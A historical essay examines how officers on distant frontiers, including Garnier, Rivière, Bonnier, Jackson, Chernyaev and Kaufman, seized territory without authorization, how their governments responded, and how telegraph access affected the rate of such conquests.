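A colony could gain from an annexation that cost the Empire as a whole more than it was worth. Suppose a territory brings a colony £50,000 a year in trade and security, costs £100,000 a year to defend, and is worth nothing to Britain. If the colony had to pay the full cost, it would leave the territory alone. But if Britain pays nine-tenths, the colony pays £10,000 and gains a net £40,000 a year, so it has reason to demand annexation.

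The Australian colonies were in roughly this position. The £15,000 that Derby asked them to share was less than a tenth of the £157,000 a year that Britain spent on its naval squadron in Australian waters. The squadron also protected British shipping, so only part of that spending was a subsidy to the colonies. McIlwraith had offered to pay for the territory's government and, if necessary, for an armed force to defend its settlers. But the largest possible cost was a war with another European power, and Britain would have borne most of it.

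The colonies had resisted paying before. In 1875 Lord Carnarvon, then colonial secretary, told them he could not persuade the English people that Australia had no special interest in New Guinea. They declined to contribute, as they had over Fiji. The premier of New South Wales objected that his colony would be paying for the territory without any share in controlling it. The complaint was reasonable, but London could have objected on the same grounds to paying for the defence of a colony whose ministers annexed territory without permission.

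At the Cape, the British Treasury paid for the regular troops who fought the frontier wars, while settlers stood to gain land and sold supplies to the army. Settlers in Natal likewise stood to gain from Frere's war in 1879, in which most of the soldiers came from Britain.

Tibet was different because Indian taxpayers paid for the expedition, as they had for earlier wars. They had no vote and could not punish Curzon's government for an expensive mistake. The indemnity would have passed some of the cost to the Tibetans. When London cut it by 50 lakhs, India had to bear about £333,000 more. For ministers, the main problem with Younghusband's terms was diplomatic, since a 75-year occupation would have contradicted what they had told Russia.

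Money gave Derby leverage over the colonies that the telegraph had not. He could not dismiss McIlwraith, but he could refuse to act until the colonies paid, and this delayed any British move for more than a year. The bargaining continued in 1885, when Stuart's government in New South Wales said it would recommend a permanent contribution only after Britain had stated its own share of the cost.

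## French officers in West Africa and Indochina

French naval officers seized Hanoi, the chief city of northern Vietnam, in 1873 and again in 1882, both times after the French government had said it did not want a war there. France gave up its first conquest within three months. After the second attack, France took the whole region, which Europeans called Tonkin, and fought China to keep it.

The Vietnamese emperor, Tu Duc, ruled Tonkin from Hue, in the centre of the country. France had taken the south, Cochinchina, in the 1860s and governed it from Saigon. By 1873 Paris could telegraph Saigon, but messages from Saigon to Hanoi still went by boat. *Inadvertent Expansion* infers from the dates of surviving letters that news took 11 to 13 days to travel from Hanoi to Saigon in 1873, and six days in 1882.

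### Garnier and the governor who sent him

Admiral Marie-Jules Dupré, the governor of Cochinchina, had wanted to occupy Hanoi since at least December 1872. In July 1873 the Duke of Broglie, the prime minister, wrote to him, "Under no circumstances, for any reason whatsoever, should you engage France in Tonkin."

That summer Vietnamese officials in Hanoi detained Jean Dupuis, a French arms dealer who had been shipping goods along the Red River, and both sides appealed to Dupré. On 28 July he told Paris that he needed to occupy Hanoi's citadel, and offered to take the blame even if it cost him his post. The telegram he received on 8 September told him only to do nothing that could expose France to "dangerous complications". Admiral d'Hornoy, the navy minister, refused much more clearly in a letter of 12 September. If that letter went by mail steamer, it may not have reached Saigon before Dupré's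 expedition left on 11 October, but Dupré already had Broglie's prohibition.

Dupré gave the command to Francis Garnier, a naval officer of thirty-four who favoured a more aggressive colonial policy. He ordered Garnier in writing to look into the dispute, make Dupuis leave, negotiate the opening of the river to trade, and "abstain from any intervention". But Garnier told his brother that he had carte blanche, and nine days after signing the orders, Dupré wrote that France would very probably have to occupy a military position in Tonkin. Dupré may have written the cautious orders mainly for Paris to read.

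Garnier reached Hanoi on 5 November and sided with Dupuis. Five days later he told his brother that he would attack the citadel, and on the 20th he captured it in less than two hours. His force then took five more towns, the last with fewer than a dozen men. On 21 December he left Hanoi with only eighteen men to chase some Black Flags, Chinese fighters who controlled the upper river. They ambushed and beheaded him.

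After Dupré received a vague answer from Paris, the government there had more than a month to forbid the expedition by telegraph. Once Garnier had sailed, Dupré, in Saigon, was too far away to stop him quickly. Dupré knew of the attack by 1 December, and an order to halt sent that day would have arrived around the 12th, when Garnier had only one more town to take. Instead Dupré wrote to Hue that he would have to occupy the whole country if the emperor did not hurry to sign a treaty. Garnier would probably have obeyed a firm order from Dupré, since he was counting on Dupré's support.

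Dupré had promised to take full responsibility, but on 4 January 1874, when he reported Garnier's death, he blamed Garnier's imprudence and claimed to know little about events in Tonkin. D'Hornoy ordered a quick withdrawal three days later. He complained that he had been unable to prevent the expedition from leaving, although he had never used the telegraph to forbid it outright.

The French left Tonkin in February but still gained from Garnier's attack. In a treaty of March 1874, the emperor recognized French rule in Cochinchina, something Dupré had sought since 1871, and promised to open the Red River to trade.

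### Rivière's second attempt

In 1882 Charles Le Myre de Vilers, the civilian governor in Saigon, won parliament's approval to send Commander Henri Rivière to double the French garrison in Hanoi to 200 men and clear the Black Flags from the river. Rivière's orders allowed force only in case of "absolute necessity". Le Myre de Vilers told him to "avoid gunfire" because "it would serve no other purpose than to embarrass us."

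Ministers had seen these orders before Rivière sailed. Admiral Jauréguiberry, the navy minister, approved them on 4 March. Charles de Freycinet, the prime minister, approved them on 16 March and added that the mission could not include occupying any neighbouring territory.

The orders still left Rivière to decide what was absolutely necessary. After he arrived on 2 April, Vietnamese troops began to reinforce the citadel, understandably after Garnier's expedition. Rivière reported this to Saigon on the 18th and captured the citadel on the 25th, at least five days before an answer could have reached him. He soon gave most of it back. Le Myre de Vilers considered recalling him and asked whether the attack had been essential, remarking that "fortresses that are taken without firing a shot are rarely to be feared". But he defended Rivière to Paris, and in June Jauréguiberry approved what Rivière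 had done so far.

Le Myre de Vilers told Rivière to expand no further, and he obeyed for more than ten months. According to *L'affaire du Tonkin*, a history by an anonymous French diplomat, the government rejected Jauréguiberry's plan for Tonkin in December 1882 but sent reinforcements anyway. About 700 men reached Rivière in late February. In March he occupied the port of Hon Gai, after hearing that a Chinese company with British backing was about to obtain mining rights nearby. He then told Saigon on the 19th that he would attack the citadel of Nam Dinh, and took it on the 27th, again before a reply could have reached him.

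Rivière told a friend that he had done what the government could not make up its mind to order, and that it would now have to act. He evidently did not know that on 5 March Jules Ferry's new cabinet had already agreed to make Tonkin a French protectorate, by force if necessary. In May the Black Flags killed and beheaded Rivière, close to where Garnier had died.

### Why Paris kept Tonkin

*Inadvertent Expansion* uses the two cases to support its theory that governments give back unauthorized conquests when they expect serious trouble from other powers. D'Hornoy's letter of September 1873 is excellent evidence for this. He refused to back Dupré's ideas of conquest, writing that he might have encouraged them in better times, but that France had "not a single ally" and no defensible frontier with Germany. He feared that English and German jealousy over Tonkin would cause trouble in Europe.

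In 1883 no European power had much at stake in Tonkin, and most French ministers wrongly thought that China, to which Vietnam paid tribute, would not fight. The war with China lasted until June 1885 and involved some 35,000 French troops at its peak. In the war and the conquest of Tonkin together, France had more than 4,200 men killed or wounded and lost over 5,200 French and colonial soldiers to disease.

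*Inadvertent Expansion* argues that ministers' expectations matter here, even if they were mistaken. But ministers may have dismissed the danger of war because they wanted Tonkin. Frédéric Bourée, the French envoy in Beijing, had reported Chinese troops entering the region and at one point called war inevitable, though he had earlier played down the risk. Ferry's cabinet recalled him.

Ministers' aims had changed before Rivière sailed. The historian Henry McAleavy describes a memorandum of October 1879 in which Jauréguiberry told the foreign minister that the 1874 treaty was worthless in practice. In July 1880 Freycinet agreed to a plan to occupy Tonkin, but his government fell before it could act. So Jauréguiberry and Freycinet, who approved Rivière's peaceful orders in 1882, had both been dissatisfied with the existing arrangement, and at least one had been ready to replace it by force.

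Parliament had changed too. In 1874 monarchists and republicans were still fighting over what kind of state France should be, and Garnier's death caused little outcry. On 15 May 1883 the Chamber of Deputies voted 351 to 48 to pay for troops and gunboats for Tonkin. It voted again, unanimously, on 26 May, the day the news of Rivière's death arrived. The same enemy had killed both officers in much the same way, so injured honour cannot by itself explain why France left after Garnier's death but sent an army after Rivière's.

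The dates also weaken the claim in *Inadvertent Expansion* that Rivière's conquest of much of the delta made it hard for Ferry's cabinet to withdraw. When the cabinet met on 5 March, Rivière had added only part of the Hanoi citadel to what France held before he came. He took Hon Gai and Nam Dinh later that month.

Fear of Germany and Britain convincingly explains the withdrawal of 1874. In 1883, the change in what ministers wanted seems to have mattered at least as much as the lower risk, though the two are hard to separate because France's recovery from defeat contributed to both. D'Hornoy had told Dupré to wait until France regained its strength. Ten years later it had, and Rivière's attack gave ministers an occasion to do what some already wanted.

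### The ministers who began the advance to the Niger

Freycinet and Jauréguiberry also started the French conquest of the Western Sudan, the region between the upper Senegal and the Niger, mostly in present-day Mali. Newbury and Kanya-Forstner, in *French Policy and the Origins of the Scramble for West Africa* (1969), date the shift to expansion to 1879 and 1880. In July 1876, the navy ministry had told the governor of Senegal that France was concentrating on its recovery in Europe and could not expand abroad. But in 1879 Freycinet, then minister of public works, promoted a railway across the Sahara, and early in 1880 Jauréguiberry asked parliament for money for a railway from Senegal towards the Niger.

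The French government was now willing to claim territory in the interior and to pay for the soldiers needed to take it. Newbury and Kanya-Forstner find that merchants' demands alone cannot explain this new policy. They give more weight to public opinion and colonial officials, but conclude that the two ministers made the crucial decisions.

The expected profits were largely imaginary. In 1880 the deputy for Senegal told parliament's budget committee that the region's trade was worth 300 million francs a year. *Conquest of the Sudan* (Klein 2010) finds no concrete economic interests there and quotes a French commander who thought the only lucrative trade was in slaves.

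In *The Conquest of the Western Sudan* (1969), which grew out of a Cambridge thesis on the military's role in forming French policy, A. S. Kanya-Forstner called the French advance military imperialism. Ministers willingly began the advance and paid for it, but they lost control of it as the officers they sent pushed further and faster than the ministers wanted.

### Borgnis-Desbordes and the dry season

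Gustave Borgnis-Desbordes, an officer of the marine artillery, led the first three campaigns, from 1880 to 1883. His instructions came from the navy minister, Admiral Cloué, and the governor of Senegal. They allowed a good deal of fighting, more than ministers admitted in public. In January 1881 an official named Michaux warned Cloué that the instructions contradicted the minister's solemn declarations of a peaceful policy and could damage his position in parliament.

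The next governor of Senegal, Canard, had trouble controlling Borgnis-Desbordes, who crossed the Niger in February 1882 and attacked the army of Samori, the ruler of a large state to the south. Canard wrote to Borgnis-Desbordes in January and again in March, and then to Paris. By 12 May Jauréguiberry, again navy minister, had issued instructions to a new governor. The timing suggests that ministers would rather lose Canard than Borgnis-Desbordes. In February 1883 Borgnis-Desbordes reached the Niger at Bamako and began building a fort there.

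A commander who asked permission before attacking might have to wait until the next year, when another officer could be in command. Steamers could carry heavy supplies up the Senegal only when the river was high, in late summer and autumn, and the troops marched in the dry months that followed. The governor, Canard, wrote to Borgnis-Desbordes on 28 January 1882, and Borgnis-Desbordes wrote to him on 11 February. If the second letter answered the first, an exchange with the governor could take up to a month, and one with Paris took longer.

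Officers also had little to gain from a season spent repairing forts and guarding supplies, whereas capturing a town might make their reputation. Louis Archinard, who commanded in the Sudan from 1888, was a lieutenant-colonel when he took Ségou in 1890. The encyclopedia article *Louis Archinard* gives his final rank as general of division. He may not have fought for promotion, but younger officers could see that his conquests had not hurt his career.

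Ministers also had few ways of checking what these men told them. London had learned what Napier was hiding in Sind because Outram's notes reached it by another route. The Sudan, by contrast, had no French settlers, and the missionaries there rarely criticized the army in public. Klein writes that information about the army came only from the army, and that commanders often ignored their political superiors. The historian Michael Crowder finds that officers on the upper Niger had "virtual autonomy of action".

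The telegraph made reports faster but did not solve this problem, because the officers who wanted to advance still wrote them. According to Roberts (2022), in *Conquest and Construction of Indirect Rule in the French Soudan, 1886–1891*, an African official named Mademba directed telegraph construction while also leading auxiliary troops for the French.

### Ségou and Timbuktu

Ségou, on the Niger, was a capital of the Tukulor empire, a Muslim state whose sultan, Ahmadu, had a treaty with France. Captain Joseph Gallieni, who negotiated the treaty, wrote in an October 1881 report that it needed to last only a few years and would lapse once France had established itself on the Niger. Until then, he wrote, it would keep the British out and lull the sultan's suspicions. The report survives in the ministry's files, so Paris had some warning of what its officers intended more than eight years before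 Archinard captured Ségou.

Archinard appointed Mari Jara king of Ségou under French protection, rather than imposing direct French rule. Roberts describes the result as a revived African kingdom. It is harder to establish how far Archinard exceeded his orders, since he wrote the official military report on the campaign, *Le Soudan français en 1889-1890*, which the national printing office published in 1891. Gallieni's report suggests that an order from Paris in 1890 might have delayed the attack, but that the army would have kept looking for a chance to carry it out.

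The advance on Timbuktu was less deliberate. Archinard's successor, Lieutenant-Colonel Eugène Bonnier, left Bordeaux on 5 August 1893 without instructions and decided to continue Archinard's policy. Later that year the government appointed a civilian governor, Albert Grodet, to bring the army under control. But a naval lieutenant, Boiteux, had already taken gunboats down the Niger towards Timbuktu on his own initiative, and Bonnier set off after him with a column. Grodet ordered Bonnier to halt, but he did not stop.

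Bonnier entered Timbuktu on 10 January 1894. Five days later Tuareg fighters surprised his camp near the town and killed him and most of his officers. A second column, under Major Joseph Joffre, arrived in February, and France kept Timbuktu. The advance had begun before Grodet reached the colony, so he was too late to prevent it. An order from Paris in August, before Bonnier sailed, would have had a much better chance of stopping it. Bonnier might still have ignored the order, but he could not have claimed that he had no instructions.

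### The officer sent to relieve Voulet

In 1898 the French government sent two captains, Paul Voulet and Julien Chanoine, from the Sudan towards Lake Chad to bring the territory in between under French protection. *Voulet–Chanoine Mission*, an encyclopedia article, quotes the colonial minister as telling Voulet, "I don't pretend to be able to give you any instructions" about his route or his treatment of African chiefs.

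The mission burned villages and massacred their inhabitants as it marched east. The government learned of this because Voulet had dismissed a lieutenant, Péteau, who described the killings in a letter to his fiancée. She passed the letter on, and it reached ministers in April 1899. It gave them a source independent of the commander, which they had seldom had in the Sudan. They ordered Lieutenant-Colonel Jean-François Klobb to catch up with the mission and take command.

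Klobb followed the trail of burned villages for weeks and sent a message ahead to tell Voulet that he was relieved of command. Voulet hid the new orders from his other officers and threatened to fire if Klobb came closer. Klobb did not believe that French officers or their African soldiers would kill a superior, and on 14 July he walked towards them. Voulet had made sure that he and Chanoine would be the only officers present, and his men shot Klobb dead.

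The next morning Voulet told his officers that he had no regrets. According to the London Review of Books, in *The Killer Trail*, he said, "I am not French any more." He planned to found an empire with his 600 men and make France pay dearly to negotiate. Chanoine joined him, but the other French officers decided to go back to the Sudan. Within days the African soldiers mutinied and killed both captains. Two of the remaining lieutenants led part of the mission on to Lake Chad, where France kept the territory that Voulet had gone to claim.

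## Generals on land frontiers: Florida and Central Asia

News could travel as slowly by horse as by ship. American troops reached the Spanish fort of St Marks, in Florida, on 6 April 1818, and news of the attack reached Washington 28 days later. In 1820 a report from New York reached London in 23 days. The United States and Russia both expanded overland, so their generals are a good test of whether unauthorized conquest depended on an ocean between commanders and their governments.

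| Message | Year | Time one way |
|---|---|---|
| Washington to Nashville, Tennessee | 1817–18 | 16 days |
| St Marks to Washington | 1818 | 28 days |
| Orenburg to the Russian front in Central Asia | 1864–65 | about a month |
| Ili, in western China, to St Petersburg | 1871 | about three weeks |

Orenburg, at the southern end of the Urals, had a telegraph to St Petersburg, so almost all the delay in communicating with Central Asia came from carrying messages across the steppe beyond it. By 1860, messages from Calcutta reached London nearly as quickly as messages from Orenburg's troops reached Orenburg.

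### What Jackson knew about his orders

In November 1817 American troops attacked Fowltown, a Creek village whose people had refused to leave, and Creeks then ambushed an American army boat. Many Creeks had lost their land to the United States and fled into Florida. Americans called them and their allies there Seminoles, and blamed them for raids across the border. Spain owned Florida but barely defended it, and the United States was negotiating to acquire it.

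On 16 December John C. Calhoun, the secretary of war, told General Edmund Gaines that he could pursue the Seminoles into Florida "unless they should shelter themselves under a Spanish post", in which case he was to notify Washington. Ten days later Calhoun gave the command to Andrew Jackson, who had become a national hero by defeating the British at New Orleans. He ordered Jackson to "adopt the necessary measures" to end the conflict and did not mention Spanish posts. Calhoun said afterwards that the restriction on Gaines obviously bound Jackson too.

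Jackson had seen the restriction and disliked it. On 6 January 1818, before he knew that he would replace Gaines, he wrote to President James Monroe that the United States should seize the whole of East Florida and could do so "without implicating the Government". He said that if somebody let him know "through any channel" that Monroe wanted Florida, he would take it in sixty days.

Monroe was ill when Jackson's letter came. Calhoun and another minister glanced at it, and it lay among the president's papers for a year. *Inadvertent Expansion* states that Jackson never received an answer. Jackson later claimed that Monroe had approved the plan through John Rhea, a Tennessee congressman, and that he had burned Rhea's letter at Monroe's request. Monroe denied this shortly before his death in 1831. Jackson's claim is hard to believe, because in June 1818 he wrote to Monroe that if the government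 disapproved of his acts, he would be consoled by having used his best judgement. If he'd had Monroe's secret consent, he would probably have reminded him of it. But Jackson had told Monroe exactly what he wanted to do, and may have taken the silence as permission.

Washington had time to stop Jackson. On 30 January Monroe asked Calhoun to instruct him not to attack any post that Spanish troops occupied. Calhoun seems never to have sent the order, for reasons nobody has discovered. Jackson arrived at St Marks 66 days after Monroe's request, more than twice as long as the order would have needed to reach him. On 25 March Monroe assured Congress that Jackson had orders to respect Spanish authority.

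### St Marks, two executions and Pensacola

Jackson crossed into Florida in mid-March. He rebuilt a ruined British fort, burned nearly three hundred Seminole houses and took St Marks on 7 April without a fight, telling its Spanish commandant that he was acting in self-defence. He also captured two British subjects, the trader Alexander Arbuthnot and the former marine Robert Ambrister, and accused them of inciting the Seminoles. After a trial at St Marks, his men hanged Arbuthnot and shot Ambrister on 29 April. Jackson told Calhoun he hoped their deaths would be "an awful example to the world".

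He then marched west to Pensacola, the capital of Spanish West Florida, because he had heard that five hundred Seminole warriors were there. He took the town on 24 May and a nearby fort four days later. He went far beyond pursuing Seminoles by shipping the Spanish governor to Havana, appointing an American one and arranging to collect taxes. On 2 June he offered to take Cuba as well.

A reply sent on 4 May to the news of St Marks could not have reached Jackson until about a week after Pensacola fell. But the Cabinet was not very alarmed by the news. Only John Quincy Adams, the secretary of state, seems to have been seriously worried, because he thought Jackson was acting "without due regard to humanity".

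Jackson probably would not have obeyed the order Monroe wanted to send. He already knew of the same restriction and had got round it by arguing self-defence. An order that named Pensacola and allowed no exceptions would have been harder to evade and might have kept him out of the town.

### Adams defends the general

Monroe's Cabinet met six times between 15 and 21 July to decide what to do about Jackson. Most ministers disapproved of his actions. Calhoun expected a war with Spain and wanted to make clear that Jackson alone was to blame. Monroe feared that other European powers would join in. He also thought that keeping Pensacola would amount to a declaration of war, which only Congress could make.

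Adams became Jackson's main defender. He had been negotiating with Spain for months, and on 11 July Luis de Onís, the Spanish minister, told him that Spain was willing to give up Florida "for nothing". Jackson had shown how little Spain could do to hold it. Adams warned that Jackson would resign and turn much of the public against the government if it disowned him. He argued that in a doubtful case "it was better to err on the side of vigor than of weakness".

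The Cabinet compromised by announcing that Jackson had acted on his own responsibility but from patriotic motives. It would return Pensacola promptly and St Marks once Spain sent enough troops to hold it, but it kept the rebuilt British fort. In November Adams told Spain to garrison Florida properly or cede it. Britain decided that the two executed men had behaved unjustifiably and that it had no reason to intervene.

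Spain ceded Florida in a treaty of 22 February 1819, and the United States gave up its claim to Texas. Earlier that winter the House of Representatives had spent nearly a month debating Jackson's conduct. Henry Clay, the Speaker, warned members not to approve military insubordination in a young republic, and reminded them of Caesar, Cromwell and Bonaparte. Every motion to condemn Jackson failed by a wide margin. In 1821 he became the first American governor of Florida.

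*Inadvertent Expansion* attributes the outcome to the low risk of war, and Monroe's correspondence supports this explanation. But the government also wanted Florida before Jackson invaded, and disagreed with him only about when and how to get it. An unauthorized conquest is much easier to keep when the government was already trying to buy the territory.

### Mathews and Texas

George Mathews, a former governor of Georgia, had tried something similar in East Florida six years earlier. President James Madison's orders allowed him to accept the province if the local authorities offered it, or to occupy it if another foreign power tried to take it. Neither happened, so Mathews organized a revolt. In March 1812 the rebels, many of them from Georgia, took Amelia Island with American gunboats standing by, and offered their conquests to the United States.

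Monroe, then secretary of state, disowned Mathews on 4 April. Mathews had described his plan in a letter to Monroe the previous August and received no reply, so slow letters had not caused the problem. No one knows whether Mathews would have obeyed a refusal. He was furious at the disavowal and died on his way to Washington to protest.

Monroe dealt with both Mathews and Jackson, but treated them very differently. Mathews had not captured St Augustine, the capital of East Florida, and he lacked Jackson's national following. The United States was also about to go to war with Britain, Spain's ally. Even so, the government abandoned Mathews before it withdrew its troops, who stayed in East Florida until 1813, after the Senate had refused to authorize the occupation.

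Jackson became cautious as president. In 1836 his friend Sam Houston led American settlers in Texas to independence from Mexico, and they voted 3,277 to 91 to join the United States. Jackson had tried to buy Texas for as much as $5 million, but he declined to annex it because he expected a war with Mexico. *Inadvertent Expansion* uses the contrast to show how much a man's view of expansion depends on his office. The comparison is a good one, though Mexico in 1836 was also more likely to fight than Spain had been in 1818.

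### Nevelskoi's flag

Russian officers had a famous example of successful disobedience. In 1850 Gennadii Nevelskoi had permission to set up a post on the Pacific coast but orders to leave the Amur River alone, because China claimed it. He knew about the prohibition but raised the Russian flag near the river's mouth anyway. A reply took at least five months, so nobody in St Petersburg could have stopped him. A committee of ministers wanted to reduce him to the ranks, but Tsar Nicholas I decorated him instead, and is supposed to have said that where the Russian flag had once been raised, it must not come down. China ceded the north bank of the Amur in 1858.

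### Chimkent

By the early 1860s Russia had two lines of forts on the Central Asian steppe, one reaching south from Orenburg and the other from Omsk in Western Siberia, with more than 1,000 kilometres between them. The khanate of Kokand, to the south, had fortresses in the gap and taxed the Kazakh nomads there. In 1863 Mikhail Chernyaev, a lieutenant colonel, went to explore the gap with orders to use force only in extreme necessity. When the town of Suzaq fired on him, he bombarded it into surrender. St Petersburg congratulated him, and the easy victory helped persuade the cautious foreign minister, Prince Alexander Gorchakov, that Russia should join the two lines without delay.

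Chernyaev's orders for 1864 were to take the town of Aulie-Ata. They also mentioned that Russia would later move the border south to the river Arys and through Chimkent, another Kokandi town. Dmitry Miliutin, the war minister, wrote that this would happen "when the time is favorable", but did not say who would decide when that was. Chernyaev captured Aulie-Ata on 4 June (Russian dates here follow the Julian calendar, then twelve days behind the Western one). He told his father that he had reached the final goal for the year.

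A month later Chernyaev marched on Chimkent. He had a military reason, because Kokandi troops were gathering there and the town lay on the only road from Aulie-Ata to Turkestan, a town another Russian column had just taken. He had too few men and turned back, but in August he informed the General Staff that he would conquer Chimkent "on my own responsibility". Miliutin complained that such an expansion had never been part of the plan and that any order would arrive too late, but he telegraphed an order to the governor-general of Western Siberia anyway. Chernyaev stormed Chimkent on 21 September.

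Chernyaev's immediate superior, Alexander Duhamel, the governor-general of Western Siberia, probably could have stopped him. Chernyaev had told Duhamel in early July that he was advancing. Messages took about a month each way, so a refusal would have reached Chernyaev before he set out again on 12 September. But Duhamel agreed that Kokand's garrison was a threat.

Tsar Alexander II called the capture "a glorious affair" and Chernyaev received two decorations. Gorchakov was unhappy about it, and explained that the planners had put Chimkent on the new border only because they thought it was on the Russian side of the Arys. It was on the other side, so Chernyaev could not take the town named in his instructions without crossing the river that was supposed to be the border.

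Within days Chernyaev marched on Tashkent, the largest city in Central Asia. He told Duhamel that he did not mean to occupy it, but on 2 October his men attacked the walls, wrongly thinking their guns had breached them. Sixteen died and 62 were wounded. Duhamel learned of the assault from private letters and accused Chernyaev of keeping it quiet. Chernyaev had made two unauthorized attacks in eleven days under the same superiors. He received medals for the success and a rebuke for the failure, an unusually clear case of selective ratification.

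### "To know when to stop"

On 21 November 1864 Gorchakov sent a circular to Russia's embassies to explain the advance to other governments. He argued that a civilized state with nomads on its border had to pacify them to protect its trade and its own people, but then faced raids from new neighbours. The United States, France in Algeria, the Dutch in their colonies and Britain in India had all advanced "less by ambition than by imperious necessity", he wrote, and "the greatest difficulty is to know when to stop". He promised that Russia would absorb the nomads and stop where it reached settled farmers and traders, with whom a state could have normal relations.

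This is the turbulent frontier thesis, written by a minister with conquests to defend, and British readers thought it hypocritical. But Gorchakov seems to have meant the promise, since he made the same argument within the government. On 31 October he had written privately that Russia had "firmly resolved not to occupy additional lands", and had recommended leaving Tashkent if Chernyaev had taken it.

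Gorchakov's circular, which argued that the advance was necessary, is much weaker as an explanation than as an excuse. He wrote as if Russia had moved into a space without governments, when it had taken fortresses from a state, Kokand. A Kokandi chronicler, Mullah Muhammad Yunus, describes two attempts that year to agree a border. The Kokandi commander, Alimqul, first turned down a line on the Arys because he would have lost control of a nomadic tribe on the far side. Chernyaev later proposed an inn halfway between Chimkent and Tashkent as the border. The chronicler was writing decades later and regretted the missed chance, so he may have made agreement sound closer than it was. Even so, Kokand was evidently a neighbour Russia could have negotiated with.

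### Tashkent

Tashkent was a settled trading city, the kind of place where Gorchakov had promised to stop. In February 1865 Miliutin ordered Chernyaev to do nothing against it until reinforcements came. Nikolai Kryzhanovskii, the new governor-general at Orenburg, passed on the Foreign Ministry's wish that Tashkent should become independent of Kokand but "a vassal of Russia". He asked Chernyaev to encourage the party in the city that wanted this, and said he would visit before the end of August.

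Chernyaev could hardly have separated Tashkent from Kokand without driving out the Kokandi garrison. He also disliked sharing the credit with Kryzhanovskii. In late April he set out with about 1,300 men, and on 2 May he wrote that a threat from Bukhara, a neighbouring state, had compelled him to advance "without awaiting the arrival of reinforcements". His troops stormed the city on 15 June, and it surrendered two days later. A reply to his letter could not have arrived from Orenburg until about the beginning of July.

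The earlier orders were clear, and he seems to have obeyed them for some months, until he found a justification for breaking them. In January he complained to a friend that, but for his instructions, he would already have driven the Kokandis out of Tashkent. Winter and his recent defeat also gave him reasons to wait.

On 20 July the interior minister wrote, "General Cherniaev took Tashkent. No one knows why or to what end." Gorchakov and Miliutin still wanted an independent Tashkent. But when Bukhara's ruler demanded that the Russians leave, Gorchakov decided that Russia could not retreat, and it annexed the city in August 1866. By then Cherniaev had lost his command. The tsar had ordered his recall in November 1865, after Cherniaev continued to defy his superiors and mismanaged the occupation's money. When he reached the capital, the ministers were cold to him, but the tsar embraced him.

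### How disobedient was Chernyaev?

In the standard account, the historian David MacKenzie argued in 1969 that distance encouraged ambitious commanders to commit the government to conquests that contradicted its policy. Morrison (2014), in *Russia, Khoqand, and the Search for a “Natural” Frontier, 1863–1865*, examined the orders and letters and found that the government's policy was less peaceful than this suggests, because the government itself planned to expand. Ministers and officers believed that a river or mountain range would provide a natural border, and they drew it across country that none of them had seen. Chernyaev exploited the resulting contradictions. In Morrison's view, he decided the timetable of the conquest but not its general direction.

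The argument is very persuasive for Chimkent, which Miliutin himself had put on the future border, but less certain for Tashkent. Morrison thinks the aim of creating a vassal state, together with Kryzhanovskii's ambition, would have led to an attack on Tashkent sooner or later. That is plausible, but an attack under Kryzhanovskii might have left a client ruler in the city, as Russia later did in Bukhara. Chernyaev's timing may therefore have affected how Russia ruled Tashkent as well as when its rule began.

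MacKenzie's evidence that Chernyaev ignored instructions and delayed bad news still stands, and Morrison accepts much of it. But the older account is wrong to contrast a capital that wanted peace with a general who wanted war. It also underrates one effect of distance. In November 1864 Miliutin wrote that the border beyond Chimkent "cannot be decided from here" and proposed leaving it to Chernyaev. Like Normanby with Hobson in New Zealand, Miliutin left to his agent a decision that he did not know enough to make himself.

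### Kaufman and the return of Ili

Konstantin von Kaufman became governor-general of Russian Turkestan in 1867, after assuring the tsar that he did not fear supervision. In 1868 he conquered Bukhara without permission and refused an order to give it back. Two years later he proposed to occupy the Ili valley, across the Chinese border, where a Muslim rebellion had ended the government's control. St Petersburg refused. In February 1871 he acknowledged in a letter to Miliutin that he had a "categorical order" not to take Chinese territory.

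In May Kaufman ordered an invasion, later saying that the rebels were a danger to Russia. His troops took the valley within weeks, and their commander declared it Russian "in perpetuity". Ministers in St Petersburg heard only afterwards. The nearest telegraph station was nearly 1,400 kilometres away, but Kaufman had already received his answer and ignored it. Faster messages might have let ministers halt the troops on the march, though his conduct over Bukhara suggests he would have argued first.

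Russia told China that it would return Ili once China could keep order there, probably without expecting this to happen soon. The Chinese general Zuo Zongtang began his campaign in March 1876 and recovered the rest of the region in less than two years. Russia then demanded concessions, and in 1879 a Chinese envoy signed a treaty giving up the valley's most important mountain passes. His government rejected the treaty and sentenced him to death. In February 1881 Russia agreed to return most of the valley in exchange for a larger payment. *Inadvertent Expansion* attributes this to Russia's fear of war with China, which had an army nearby and was willing to fight. In 1818 Monroe had offered to return St Marks to Spain on a similar condition, but Spain had no army to send.

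Losing Ili did not cost Kaufman his post. He governed Turkestan until he died in 1882, and his successor was Chernyaev.

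## Comparing hundreds of cases: what the telegraph changed

Historians write more about a general like Chernyaev than about one who asked permission and waited for an answer, so case histories are a poor guide to how common unauthorized conquest was. In *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, Anderson (2022) estimated that men on the spot began nearly a quarter of great-power expansions without authority from the capital. *Inadvertent Expansion*, his longer study, counts 258 times that great powers took territory between 1816 and 2014. Anderson could classify 251 of these, and in 55 of them, or 22 per cent, nobody in the capital had given permission. The unauthorized share was 8 per cent where the territory had a telegraph station and 38 per cent where it had none.

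### Who gave the order?

The list covers nine states while they ranked as great powers, such as Britain until 1945 and China from 1950. An acquisition qualifies if the state successfully took foreign territory, by force or pressure, from people who lived there or claimed it, and meant to keep it. The list therefore excludes purchases such as Alaska, temporary occupations and failed invasions.

Anderson then looked for the person who had ordered each acquisition. He called an acquisition intentional if he found evidence that the head of government or a foreign, defence or colonial minister had authorized it in advance. In wartime he also accepted orders from the military high command. He called it inadvertent if one primary source or at least two secondary sources indicated that none of these authorities had approved it beforehand. *Inadvertent Expansion* reports that three of the 55 inadvertent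 cases fall short of this standard of evidence.

Britain made 20 of the 55 inadvertent acquisitions and France 19. Russia made seven, Germany and Japan four each, and the United States one, in Florida. Of the 55, 29 date from 1870 or later, when London already had a dependable telegraph to India. But 19 of those 29 territories had no telegraph station of their own, and many of them were in the African interior, which the cables reached late.

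### With and without a telegraph station

The dataset that Anderson has published records whether the global telegraph network reached each territory when the great power took it. His figures give this table:

| | Inadvertent | Intentional | Total | Share inadvertent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 10 | 121 | 131 | 8% |
| No station | 45 | 75 | 120 | 38% |
| All | 55 | 196 | 251 | 22% |

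Even without a telegraph, the capital had authorized most acquisitions in advance.

Territories with a station were often closer to the capital, and great powers tended to take them later, so the difference might have had other causes. Anderson therefore used a regression, which estimates how much each factor matters while holding the others constant. The table below gives his main results in percentage points. A minus sign means an acquisition was less likely to be inadvertent.

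| Factor | Estimated difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | −23.4 | 7.4 |
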